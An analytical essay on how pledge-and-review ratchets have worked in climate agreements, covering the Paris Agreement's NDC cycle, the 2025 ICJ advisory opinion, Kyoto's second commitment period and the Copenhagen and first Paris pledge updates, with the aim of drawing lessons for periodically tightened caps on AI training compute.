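# Pledge-and-Review Ratchets in Climate Agreements, Their Record of Tightening, and What It Implies for Compute Caps

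## How a pledge-and-review ratchet works

Under a pledge-and-review agreement, each state sets its own target, reports on it, undergoes a review and returns after a fixed interval with a new target. Japan proposed the method for climate change in 1991. Governments rejected it in 1995 in favour of negotiated targets, revived it at Copenhagen in 2009, and made it the core of the Paris Agreement in 2015. A ratchet adds a rule or expectation that each new target be at least as strict as the last. It is still unclear whether periodic review can get states to tighten limits they set themselves.

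The first targets under the Paris Agreement did not put the world on course to meet the agreement's temperature goals, and the governments that adopted it acknowledged this at the time. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, writing for the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, concluded that the agreement's success would depend on whether later rounds ratcheted up the targets.

The same question arises for compute caps. A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Researchers keep finding training methods that get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed cap would allow steadily stronger models. To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

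The usual alternative to pledge-and-review is a negotiated target, and the standard climate example is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Governments negotiated a target for each developed country and listed the targets in an annex. Together, 37 states and the European Union had to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The International Court of Justice noted in 2025 that a state that missed its target could be committing an internationally wrongful act, a breach for which it answers to other states.

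Some governments wanted the Paris Agreement to include binding national targets, annexed to the treaty. Others wanted to keep the Copenhagen model, in which each state has to make a pledge but decides for itself what to pledge. According to *The ICJ and the UN Climate Regime* (2025), a commentary on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the compromise was a clause that requires every party to have a target but does not specify what the target must contain.

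### One turn of the Paris cycle

Under the *Paris Agreement*, the cycle begins with a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate target and plan that each party sets for itself. The United States' first NDC was to cut emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. Some other governments have set different kinds of targets, such as for emissions per unit of economic output. Each party sends its NDC to the secretariat of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which also serves the Paris Agreement. The secretariat enters the NDC in a public registry.

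Each party submits an explanation with its target, including why it considers the target fair and ambitious. Under the Paris Rulebook, the detailed rules that governments adopted in 2018, parties largely decide for themselves what this explanation contains, as the Oxford law professor Lavanya Rajamani shows in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* (2026). A party supplies the listed information only "as applicable" to the kind of NDC it has chosen.

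Every two years, the party then submits a transparency report with an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to follow its progress. Technical experts review the report for consistency and clarity. Other governments then discuss the party's progress with it in a session that the treaty calls "facilitative". The Rulebook forbids the experts to review whether an NDC is adequate, and the governments' session deals only with whether the party is carrying out the NDC it chose.

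Every five years the parties hold a global stocktake, which compares their collective progress with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first ended in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. The Rulebook bars the stocktake from focusing on individual parties, so a government can agree that the world is doing too little without conceding anything about its own efforts.

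Parties submit new NDCs about two years after each stocktake, in 2025, 2030 and so on. Each party must take the stocktake's outcome into account but decides for itself how. Under the treaty, each new NDC is expected to go further than the party's previous one.

No step in this loop raises a target automatically, so the pressure to raise targets has to come from the people who read the documents. A government may go further once it sees that its trading rivals have done so. Campaigners can compare a weak pledge with a neighbour's stronger one. A ministry that wants a stricter domestic target gets a date by which the cabinet must decide.

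### Which rules bind

The articles that make up the ratchet differ a good deal in legal force, and the strictest of them concern paperwork.

| Article | What it asks for | Whether it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, first sentence | Prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs | Yes; the party must deliver the document | The Article 15 committee may take up the case; no penalty |
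| 4.2, second sentence | Pursue domestic measures aimed at the NDC's objectives | Yes, as a duty of best efforts; a missed target is not in itself a breach | No treaty body judges the effort; other states may allege a wrongful act |
| 4.3 | Each new NDC "will represent a progression" and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition" | Disputed | No treaty body may judge the content; other states may allege a wrongful act if the article binds |
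| 4.9 | A new NDC every five years, informed by the stocktake | Yes | As for 4.2 if the NDC is missing; no procedure if the party ignores the stocktake |
| 4.11 | A party may adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition" | A permission; its limits are in dispute | No procedure |
| 13 | Report emissions and progress; undergo review | Yes | The committee may take up missing reports; no penalty |
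| 14 | Take stock of collective progress every five years | Yes, for the parties' conference as a body | Nothing for any single party |
| 15 | A committee of experts to promote compliance | Creates the committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" | Not applicable |

Submitting an NDC is one of the firmest duties under the Paris rules, and governments have treated it lightly. New NDCs were due in February 2025. By early April, the compliance committee had begun considering the cases of 171 parties, nearly nine in ten, for failing to submit one. Rajamani cites the figure to show that the committee works efficiently within its mandate, which seems right. It also suggests that very few governments worry about appearing before the committee.

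### Whether a party may weaken its target

A ratchet is meant to prevent backsliding, which means replacing a target with a weaker one, either openly or by changing the baseline or accounting. Lawyers disagree about whether the Paris Agreement prohibits this. The disagreement became urgent in May 2017, when the US government was deciding whether to stay in the agreement and some officials hoped to stay with a weaker target.

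The permissive reading appears in *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American nonprofit. Bodansky contributed to it, as did Susan Biniaz, a former deputy legal adviser at the US State Department. On this reading, Article 4.11 encourages a party that revises its target to raise it but does not forbid lowering it. The duty to "maintain" successive NDCs requires a party to always have one in place, but not to keep any particular one.

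The brief adds that some governments wanted to ban downward revision during the negotiations, but others rejected this for two reasons. A state that can never loosen its target may offer less at the start, and a party in difficulty would do less damage by adjusting its target than by leaving. Article 28 lets a party leave on a year's notice once three years have passed, and the United States has since left twice. Laurence Tubiana, France's climate envoy at the Paris talks, agreed that month that countries could legally weaken their targets, but said the US government should not do so.

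Jonathan Church, a lawyer at the environmental legal group ClientEarth, argued in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge?* (2017) that Article 4.11 does not let parties lower their targets at will. He reasoned that a treaty's words take their meaning partly from its object and purpose. Rising ambition is central to the purpose of the Paris Agreement, so allowing targets to fall at will would defeat the articles on progression. He read the words "with a view to" in Article 4.11 as a requirement about motive, so that a party may adjust its NDC only to serve greater ambition in the long run. Under this reading, a developing country that was unable to carry out its plan could slow down temporarily to avoid abandoning it, but a government that cut its target to create coal mining jobs would be in breach.

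C2ES has the stronger case on the drafting history, since negotiators considered an outright ban and dropped it, as Church acknowledges. Church points to a draft from a week before the end of the talks that allowed lower ambition only in special circumstances, but the removal of that wording can support either side. The two readings may differ little in practice. Church accepts that it can be hard to say which of two NDCs is more ambitious, and almost any government can find a long-term reason for a short-term retreat, which no treaty body has the authority to reject as a pretext.

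### The 2025 advisory opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly its opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The opinion is not binding, but all 15 judges supported it and it carries considerable legal and political weight, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes. The court rejected several states' argument that the content of an NDC was a matter for the party alone.

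The International Court of Justice relied on Article 4.3, which uses "will" where a treaty duty would normally use "shall". The court read "will" as prescriptive, so a party's NDCs must become more demanding over time, but it did not define what counts as more demanding. It also held that "highest possible ambition" is not wholly for the party to judge, and that an NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which the court took to be 1.5°C. One of its reasons was that the duties to report and account for NDCs would be pointless if a party could put anything it liked in them.

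The court applied a standard of due diligence, which it called stringent. Each party must do its utmost, judged by its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Benoit Mayer had already argued in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard* (2024) that the phrase "highest possible ambition" could in some circumstances help determine whether a state had met such a duty. Parties must likewise make their best efforts to carry out their NDCs, but the court did not require them to guarantee the result.

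Völkerrechtsblog welcomed all this as the end of the idea that Paris targets are voluntary. Rajamani is more doubtful about the step from "will" to "shall". The negotiators chose their verbs with care, and eleven of the nineteen paragraphs of Article 4 contain "shall". Elsewhere in the article, "will" expresses a prediction, for example that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. Rajamani therefore reads Article 4.3 as a strong expectation, not an obligation. This objection deserves attention because Rajamani acted as a lawyer for Vanuatu in the case, on the side that wanted a strong opinion. Rajamani thinks the court argued well on the other point, that an NDC's content has to meet some standard.

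The test itself is also hard to apply, because the court held that the NDCs must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C "when taken together". A government cannot tell from this whether its own target is lawful unless someone divides the total among the parties, and the factors the court listed are not a formula for doing so. The bodies that might have worked out a formula case by case are not allowed to review the content of an NDC.

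The opinion's effect on Article 4.11 is also unsettled, because the court did not mention that article when it set out the parties' duties under the Paris Agreement. Anzhela Shmakova, in *States’ Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2026), a paper from a Russian research centre, concludes that the agreement generally prohibits a party from going below its previous NDC. That follows fairly directly from the court's reading if the weaker target comes in the party's next five-yearly NDC. It is less clear if the party weakens its current NDC partway through its term, although the court's standards cover the NDCs that parties maintain as well as those they prepare.

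Governments have given the opinion a mixed reception. Shmakova reports that the General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. But the decisions of the November 2025 climate conference in Belém do not mention it. National courts may matter more. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled Dutch climate policy unlawful because it fell short of an equitable contribution to the 1.5°C limit, and the court cited the opinion in support of that limit.

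### Four meanings of "tightening"

Even if every party obeyed Article 4.3 as the court reads it, "more demanding" could still mean several things. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Its old target for 2035 was 95 million tonnes and its new one is 85 million. The new target is stricter on paper, and anyone comparing the two documents would count it as progress.

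Now suppose that old coal plants are closing and solar power is cheap, so analysts expect emissions of 80 million tonnes in 2035 whatever the government does. The new target then requires no extra effort. It would have to be below 80 million tonnes to be tighter in the sense of requiring a change of course. This is harder to establish, because forecasters disagree about the expected trend, and a government that wants its target to look ambitious has a reason to choose a high forecast.

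A target below the trend is still only a statement of intent. Tightening can also mean that a policy is in force, such as a carbon price, a ban on new coal plants, or an efficiency standard that inspectors enforce. Governments sometimes announce the target years before the policy, but they also sometimes pass the policy first and write the target to match. In that case, the NDC records a decision that the review cycle may have had little influence on.

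A ratchet is meant to lower emissions, but lower emissions are the hardest result to attribute to a treaty. A policy may cut emissions less than expected, and emissions may fall because of a recession or a cheaper fuel, even in a country that never changed its target.

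## Kyoto's second commitment period, 2013–2020

Each Kyoto target applied for a fixed span of years, called a commitment period. To set targets for the next period, governments had to negotiate and ratify an amendment to the protocol. They did this only once, for 2013–2020. The episode is the main evidence from climate policy on what happens when states renegotiate binding limits at the end of a term.

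*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final data on emissions and carbon trading to check the 36 countries that took part throughout the first period, 2008–2012. All 36 complied, though nine emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the excess by acquiring emission units from elsewhere, as the protocol permitted. As a group, the countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. But 2.2 billion tonnes of that was "hot air", emission cuts that came from the economic collapse of the former Soviet bloc before governments signed the protocol.

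### From Montreal to Doha

Talks on the second period began in Montreal in 2005, seven years before the first was due to end. In Bali in 2007, governments adopted a roadmap for a new treaty, and two groups of negotiators then worked in parallel, one on new Kyoto targets and the other on long-term action under the parent convention (Morel and Shishlov, 2014, *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*). Governments hoped to settle everything as a package at Copenhagen in 2009. IFDD (2013), a sustainable development institute of the French-speaking countries, reports that they failed to agree on either the size of the cuts or the legal form. Many governments made pledges outside Kyoto instead.

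Countries then began to drop out of the second period. In December 2010, Russia and Japan notified the UN that they would not take on a second target. A year later, in Durban, the remaining parties agreed to go ahead with a second period, and Canada gave notice that it was leaving the protocol altogether. Governments adopted the new targets in Doha on 8 December 2012, 24 days before the period began.

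Russia objected in the closing session to a late change in the rules on surplus allowances. Parnell reported at the time, in *Belarus threaten to leave Kyoto Protocol after Doha controversy*, that the conference president brought down the gavel anyway, saying that there was consensus and that Russia's concerns would go on record.

### Stricter numbers for fewer countries

The Doha Amendment, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), set individual emissions targets for 37 countries and the European Union. The countries were the EU's 27 members, Croatia, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Australia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Together, these parties aimed to cut their emissions to at least 18 per cent below the 1990 level over 2013–2020, compared with 5 per cent in the original protocol.

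Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties to the protocol without a target for the new period. New Zealand set its 2020 target under the framework convention. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it.

Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended. Its target was 6 per cent below the 1990 level, and Morel and Shishlov calculate that its emissions in 2008–2012 averaged 18.5 per cent above that level. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target was to lose the right to trade emission units and receive a smaller allowance in the next period, but the parties never adopted the amendments needed to make this binding. A country could also avoid the smaller allowance by declining a target for the next period, since it would then have no allowance to reduce.

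The share of global emissions covered by Kyoto targets shrank at every stage. The 38 countries that accepted targets in 1997 produced 39 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2010. Without the United States and Canada, the share was 24 per cent. Morel and Shishlov put the share for the second period at less than 15 per cent.

The targets of those who stayed look much stricter than before when set against 1990. They look different against what the countries were already emitting. Morel and Shishlov made both comparisons:

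| Party | 2008–2012 target, against base year | 2013–2020 target, against base year | 2013–2020 target, against actual emissions in 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (27 states) | −7.9% | −20% | −2% |
| Norway | +1% | −16% | −19% |
| Switzerland | −8% | −15.8% | −16% |
| Australia | +8% | −0.5% | −5% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −24% | +81% |
| Belarus | none in force | −12% | +37% |
| Kazakhstan | none | −5% | +34% |
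| All parties with second-period targets | −5.6% | −18% | +5% |
| The same, without Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | −6.4% | −18% | −2% |

The targets as first submitted would therefore have let the group's emissions rise by 5 per cent. Norway and Switzerland accepted limits well below their emissions at the time, but they are small emitters. The EU accounted for most of the total, and its target was barely below its existing emissions. It had also written its 20 per cent cut into European law in 2009, three years before the Doha amendment, and Morel and Shishlov describe its Kyoto target as a translation of that law.

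### Surplus allowances and the rule against them

Under Kyoto, a country received one allowance for each tonne its target let it emit. If it emitted less, it could sell the remaining allowances or keep them for the next period. Surplus allowances are those left over because a target was higher than what the country would have emitted anyway. By 2012 the surplus was more than 13 billion allowances, of which Russia held 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion, according to *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013), a paper for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. If governments had used the whole surplus, the countries with second-period targets could have met those targets without further action until well after 2020.

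Ukraine shows how the surplus arose. Its first target let it emit as much as in 1990. But its economy had shrunk drastically before governments agreed the targets in 1997, and in 2008–2012 its emissions were 57 per cent below the 1990 level. For the second period Ukraine offered a 24 per cent cut from 1990, which would still have allowed 706.5 million tonnes a year when the country was emitting 389.9 million.

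Small island states proposed a remedy, which became Article 3.7ter of the amendment. It compares a country's new allowances with its recent emissions and cancels the excess:

*Allowances cancelled = allowances for 2013–2020 − (8 × average annual emissions in 2008–2010)*

Ukraine's target would have given it 5.65 billion allowances over eight years. The rule would have cancelled about 2.53 billion of them, leaving 3.12 billion, enough to cover eight years of emissions at the 2008–2010 level. Kollmuss's paper projects that Ukraine would emit about 3.54 billion tonnes over the period. It would therefore have had 2.1 billion allowances to spare without the rule, but would have been 0.4 billion short with it. In effect, the rule would have increased Ukraine's required cut from 24 to 58 per cent.

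Ukraine could not easily use its old surplus either. Countries could use allowances saved from the first period only to cover emissions above their official second-period targets, and Ukraine's was still the 24 per cent cut. Morel and Shishlov calculated that Ukraine's emissions would have had to rise by 79 per cent before it could use any. Otherwise, it would have had to formally adopt the 58 per cent cut. Ukraine did neither, and attached a footnote to its target rejecting any cancellation of its "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

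The rule affected Belarus and Kazakhstan in the same way, and they had no old surplus to draw on. A Belarusian negotiator told Reuters within days that Belarus should leave the protocol. None of the three countries accepted the amendment (UNFCCC, *Status of submission and review of reports under the Kyoto Protocol*, 2025). The three accounted for about 98 per cent of the 3.6 billion allowances that Kollmuss expected the rule to cancel. Almost all the rest were Australia's. Its new target was slightly above its recent emissions in Kollmuss's figures but below them in Morel and Shishlov's.

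The rule, the strictest provision agreed at Doha, did keep new surplus allowances out of the system, but mainly because it led the three countries that would have received them to stay out of the second period. All three remained parties to the protocol, but their emissions then had no Kyoto limit.

Governments set looser rules for the surplus from the first period. Countries could carry all of it forward into a reserve, but each could buy from other countries' reserves only up to 2 per cent of its own first-period allowance, and countries without a second-period target could not sell. Australia, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco declared that they would not buy any, and EU law did not let member states use the surplus towards the EU's own 2020 goals.

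This made the old allowances nearly worthless for the time being but did not abolish them. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets* (2019) counted 14.1 billion that still existed and warned that several governments wanted to use Kyoto units after 2020. Australia proposed to count its overachievement under Kyoto towards its 2030 Paris Agreement target, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). A loose target in one period can thus weaken later targets.

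### Two ways to tighten, neither of them used

Many governments at Doha knew that the new targets were weak, and they wrote in two means of strengthening them before 2020.

The rules for Kyoto's second commitment period required every developed country with a target to "revisit" it by 2014 at the latest. Each country had to report by 30 April of that year on whether it intended to raise its ambition, and ministers would then discuss the reports. The benchmark was a combined cut by developed countries of at least 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020.

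The other was an adjustment procedure, a treaty rule that lets parties change a limit without a new ratified amendment. A country that wanted a stricter target could propose it at least three months before the annual meeting. The change passed unless more than three-quarters of the parties present and voting objected, and it bound the country from the following 1 January. The country also had to give up the matching number of allowances so that the stricter target would have a real effect. A country could use the procedure only to tighten its own target, whereas under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances a majority can impose a cut on other parties.

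The ministers met in Bonn on 5 June 2014. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's account of the meeting, *Rapport sur la table ronde ministérielle de haut niveau* (2014), only four submissions had arrived, from the EU (jointly with Iceland), Australia, Liechtenstein and Norway. None contained a stricter target. The EU repeated its offer to move from a 20 to a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. Norway would move to 40 per cent if this helped bring about an ambitious global agreement. Australia planned to review its targets in 2015, in light of what its main trading partners were doing. Liechtenstein explained how it expected to meet its existing target.

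The EU and Norwegian offers were conditional pledges, meaning stricter targets that apply only if other states act or money is provided. Both had already appeared in nearly the same words in the footnotes to the Doha Amendment.

The co-chairs noted in the UNFCCC's *High-level Ministerial Round Table on Increased Ambition of Kyoto Protocol Commitments* (2014) that the countries with targets reaffirmed them and that many developing countries were disappointed that none intended to go further. Chiew and Bose, who covered the meeting for the advocacy group Third World Network, reported that developing countries also objected to the conditions. No adjustment seems to have followed, since the secretariat's 2025 compliance note still uses the second-period targets that governments adopted in 2012.

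The EU's own projections suggest that the cost of further cuts was not what kept it from tightening its target. Its submission projected that existing policies would bring emissions 24.5 per cent below the base-year level in 2020, and that it would finish the second period with a surplus of 1.3 billion tonnes. Morel and Shishlov had pointed out a month before the meeting that the EU could use its surplus from the first period to adopt the 30 per cent target under Kyoto without any new measures. The EU still did not adopt it, and told the secretariat that it would discuss higher ambition for all countries in the negotiations that later produced the Paris Agreement. Most likely, the EU saw little point in conceding a stricter target to a group with less than 15 per cent of world emissions when it could still offer one in exchange for action by other countries.

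### In force for one day

Another defect of the adjustment procedure was that it was part of the Doha Amendment, which had no legal force until 90 days after three-quarters of Kyoto's parties had accepted it. With 192 parties, this meant 144 acceptances, according to the UNFCCC's status page for the amendment.

Ten parties had accepted the Doha Amendment by the time of the Bonn meeting, a year and a half into the period. Germany, Spain, Sweden and Belgium joined only in November 2017, according to IISD's news item *Doha Amendment reaches 88 ratifications*. A year later, 122 parties had accepted, with Poland among the latest (IISD, 2018). Nigeria supplied the last acceptance needed on 2 October 2020. The United Nations' formal notice to governments, *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), gave the date of entry into force as 31 December 2020, which was also the last day of the second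 commitment period. Any adjustment made under the amendment once it was in force would have taken effect on 1 January 2021 at the earliest, after the targets had expired.

The threshold explains much of the delay. It counted every party to the protocol, and most were developing countries whose parliaments and cabinets had to find time for an amendment that set no targets for them. Most of the countries that had still not ratified in 2020 were in this position, according to Climate Home News. Some of these countries had been demanding that others ratify. In 2018, when the amendment needed 29 more acceptances, Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, complained that more than 29 of the missing parties belonged to the countries and groups calling most loudly for it.

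Governments with targets also had little need for the amendment to enter into force quickly, because the Doha decision let them apply it provisionally, or carry out their commitments under domestic law, from 1 January 2013. A country that wanted a stricter target could have used the same route or cancelled some of its allowances. The late entry into force was therefore more an embarrassment than a cause of the missing ambition. It does show that ratification can be a slow way to update a limit, since the amendment became law only at the end of the eight-year period it covered.

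### Whether Kyoto changed emissions

Countries with Kyoto targets met them in both periods, as the treaty's defenders point out. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Emission reductions under Kyoto Protocol pave way for increased ambition* reports that emissions in the participating countries averaged 22 per cent below 1990 levels in 2013–2020, compared with the 18 per cent they had promised. All 35 remaining parties filed final accounts. Expert reviewers raised a possible compliance problem for only one, Liechtenstein, and the compliance committee settled its last open case in September 2025, as the UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports.

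Michael Grubb, a professor of energy and climate policy at University College London, goes further and credits the protocol with a substantial effect in the first period. His evidence is that emissions in the EU and Japan in 2008–2012 were at least 20 per cent lower than the central projections forecasters made after the protocol's adoption in 1997. Compliance cost the EU less than 0.1 per cent of GDP and Japan even less, between a quarter and a tenth of what many experts had expected. Grubb concludes that international legal commitments matter.

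A gap of 20 per cent is large, but the method cannot separate Kyoto's effect from other causes the forecasters did not foresee. Morel and Shishlov find that developed countries' emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis. They also point to the growth of services, a cleaner energy mix and the shift of manufacturing abroad, which moves emissions without reducing them. The low cost fits both Grubb's view that cutting emissions was cheaper than expected and the view that the targets required little.

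The case that Kyoto had some effect is strongest in Europe. Morel and Shishlov think the EU's 1997 commitment clearly encouraged its climate policies. They are less sure it encouraged the largest one, the EU carbon market, because the EU approved that in 2003, when it was uncertain whether the protocol would enter into force.

They also tested how demanding the first-period targets were by removing the hot air from the total. The 36 countries then missed their combined target by only 32 million tonnes a year, a gap that the protocol's forestry rules would have closed. The countries outside the former Soviet bloc had therefore done roughly what they promised without relying on its surplus. When the United States and Canada were also included, the shortfall grew to about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, or 6.4 per cent of base-year emissions. Kyoto would have required considerably more effort without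 hot air and with every original member.

World emissions rose significantly over the second period. A 2019 UN Environment Programme report, cited by Climate Home News, found that emissions were almost exactly at the level an earlier scenario had projected for 2020 if no country adopted new climate policies after 2005. The countries with second-period targets produced less than 15 per cent of world emissions, so even full compliance could not have made much difference. Governments never negotiated a third commitment period.

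## From the Copenhagen pledges to the first Paris update, 2009–2022

The pledges governments made outside the Kyoto Protocol after the Copenhagen conference were the first attempt at pledge-and-review on a world scale. The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 invited developed countries to submit emissions targets for 2020, and developing countries to submit actions to limit their emissions, by the end of January 2010. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Governments Confirm Climate Accord Pledges, No New Commitment*, 55 countries, which produced 78 per cent of world emissions from energy use, responded at first. At Cancún a year later, the parties to the climate convention formally took note of the developed countries' targets, which the UNFCCC secretariat listed in its *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets* (2011).

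By 2013, 99 countries had 2020 goals under the convention, compared with 37 in 1997, according to the *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) by the Climate Change Authority, an official adviser to the Australian government. These countries produced more than 80 per cent of world emissions, while those with targets in Kyoto's second period produced less than 15 per cent.

The Copenhagen round did little to make targets stricter. Most developed countries had announced a 2020 target before or during the talks, and Third World Network compared those announcements with the pledges submitted by February 2010. Of 39 developed countries, only Russia, Croatia and Belarus had raised their targets. Canada had lowered its target, and the rest had pledged what they had already announced. The law article *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* also finds that no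 major emitter strengthened its offer during the two weeks of talks.

In Durban in 2011, the parties to the UNFCCC urged developed countries to raise their 2020 targets. The pledges still left a large emissions gap, the difference between emissions under the pledges and those consistent with a temperature goal. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates this gap every year. Its 2013 estimate for 2020, as quoted by the Climate Change Authority, was 8 to 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the 2°C goal.

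### Offers that depended on other countries

Much of the apparent ambition in the Copenhagen pledges was conditional. Several developed countries offered a stricter figure if others acted too, and Japan and New Zealand at first made only conditional offers. The table compares some of these pledges with the targets the Climate Change Authority recorded in early 2014.

| Party | Unconditional pledge for 2020 | Conditional pledge | Main condition | Position in early 2014 |
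|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Comparable cuts by other developed countries and adequate contributions by developing ones | Unchanged |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts in line with 2°C | Unchanged |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15%, or 25% | A global agreement, with more demanding terms for 25% | Unchanged |
| New Zealand | None | 10–20% below 1990 | A comprehensive global agreement | 5% unconditionally; 10–20% still conditional |
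| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | All major economies take part and agree on ambitious targets | 3.8% below 2005 |

EU leaders had made the 30 per cent offer well before Copenhagen and confirmed it in December 2008. Five months after Copenhagen, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) judged that the conditions for the offer were "clearly not met", but also showed that the recession had made the existing 20 per cent target easier to reach. In 2008 the Commission had expected a 20 per cent cut to cost at least €70 billion in the year 2020, and it now expected €48 billion. A 30 per cent cut would cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the original estimate for 20 per cent.

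The lower price did not change the EU's position. Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks* reports that before the Durban talks, the EU's lead negotiator, Artur Runge-Metzger, said relaxing the conditions was "politically not on the cards". The UNFCCC's *Report on the technical review of the third biennial report* (2018) still recorded 20 per cent as the target and 30 per cent as a conditional offer, although EU emissions in 2015 were already 23.7 per cent below the 1990 level. It attributed the fall to causes including climate policies, renewable energy, a shift from coal to gas, structural change and recession.

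Australia gave far more detailed conditions. For a 15 per cent cut, for example, advanced economies had to be reducing their combined emissions to 15–25 per cent below 1990 levels, and global action had to be on track to stabilise greenhouse gases at 510–540 parts per million.

The Climate Change Authority checked each condition and concluded that the world had met those for going beyond 5 per cent but not those for 25 per cent. It was unclear whether the conditions for 15 per cent had been met, since studies put the advanced economies' combined cut at 12 to 18 per cent and the likely greenhouse gas concentration at about 550 parts per million. Several business groups argued that the world had not met even the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent, because major developing economies had not promised substantial restraint. The Authority replied that this requirement applied only to the 15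 and 25 per cent targets.

Australia kept its 5 per cent target, which both major parties had supported for over a decade, according to the Devpolicy Blog (2020). The policy's wording allowed this because the government had said it would not go beyond 5 per cent until certain conditions held, but had not promised to go further once they did.

Neither the EU's vague conditions nor Australia's precise ones triggered a stricter target, and each decided for itself whether others had met its terms. The EU, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Australia were also all waiting for comparable cuts by other developed countries, so each could cite the others' caution as a reason for its own.

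Countries did not always drop a pledge when its conditions went unmet, however. The United States had submitted its target of 17 per cent below the 2005 level expecting Congress to pass a climate law. Congress did not pass one, but President Obama kept the target and pursued it through existing powers.

### The first Paris pledges and their update

Most governments submitted their first Paris pledges in 2015, generally with targets for 2030. Some targets were loose enough that a government could tighten them without changing its policies. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2021* found that ten G20 members were likely to meet their original targets with policies already in force. India, Russia and Turkey were heading for emissions at least 15 per cent below their target levels.

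The decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement asked parties with targets for 2025 to submit a new NDC by 2020, while those with targets for 2030 only had to "communicate or update" their existing one by then. The pandemic delayed the Glasgow climate conference by a year, and the deadline informally moved to 2021, as the World Resources Institute's *The State of Nationally Determined Contributions* (2023) explains.

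By 30 September 2021, a month before the conference, 121 parties with just over half of world emissions had submitted new or updated NDCs. UNEP found that 49 per cent of these NDCs would lead to lower emissions in 2030 than the previous ones and that about 18 per cent would not. It could not compare the remaining 33 per cent, usually because the older NDC was too vague. By the time of the conference, 152 parties had submitted new or updated NDCs.

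UNEP estimated that the NDCs submitted by September would reduce world emissions in 2030 by 2.9 billion tonnes compared with the previous round. About 0.3 billion of this came from factors other than the new pledges, including lower forecasts for aviation and shipping. China, Japan and South Korea had also announced stricter targets but not yet submitted them. Including these targets raised the estimated reduction to just over 4 billion tonnes, or 7.5 per cent. UNEP put the cut required at 30 per cent for 2°C and 55 per cent for 1.5°C, so the round would deliver a quarter of the cut needed for 2°C and about a seventh of that needed for 1.5°C.

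Other organisations reached different totals. The World Resources Institute, using a cut-off a year later, found that 74 of 139 new or updated NDCs would lower 2030 emissions, 23 would not, and 42 could not be compared. The UNFCCC's *2022 NDC Synthesis Report* (2022) found that 74 per cent of updating parties had strengthened their commitments. UNDP (2022), the UN's development agency, reported greater ambition in 91 per cent of the 94 updates it had supported.

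| Source | Cut-off date | Share that tightened | Reduction in 2030 emissions against earlier NDCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | 30 September 2021 | 49% of NDCs | 2.9 billion tonnes; just over 4 billion with announced targets |
| World Resources Institute | September 2022 | 53% of NDCs | 5.5 billion tonnes |
| UNFCCC | 23 September 2022 | 74% of parties | 4.8 billion tonnes |
| UNDP | 31 March 2022 | 91% of the NDCs it supported | No estimate |

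The organisations disagree partly because they counted different things. The EU submits one NDC for itself and its 27 members, so it counts once in a tally of NDCs and 28 times in a tally of parties. UNDP covered only countries it had helped, nearly all of them developing countries.

The meaning of the old target was also often unclear. The UNFCCC secretariat found that 84 per cent of updating parties had changed the basis of their targets, such as the reference level or the forecast of emissions without new policies. For some parties, this significantly altered the emissions the target implied. Better data can justify such a change, but a government can also use it to present a looser limit as a tighter one. UNEP found that the new targets of two G20 members would allow more emissions than their old ones.

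The World Resources Institute also compared the 74 stricter NDCs with each country's expected emissions. Eighteen were still above the business-as-usual trend, and the countries that submitted them produced 14 per cent of world emissions. The other 56, or 40 per cent of the 139 NDCs, were stricter than before and not known to be above the trend.

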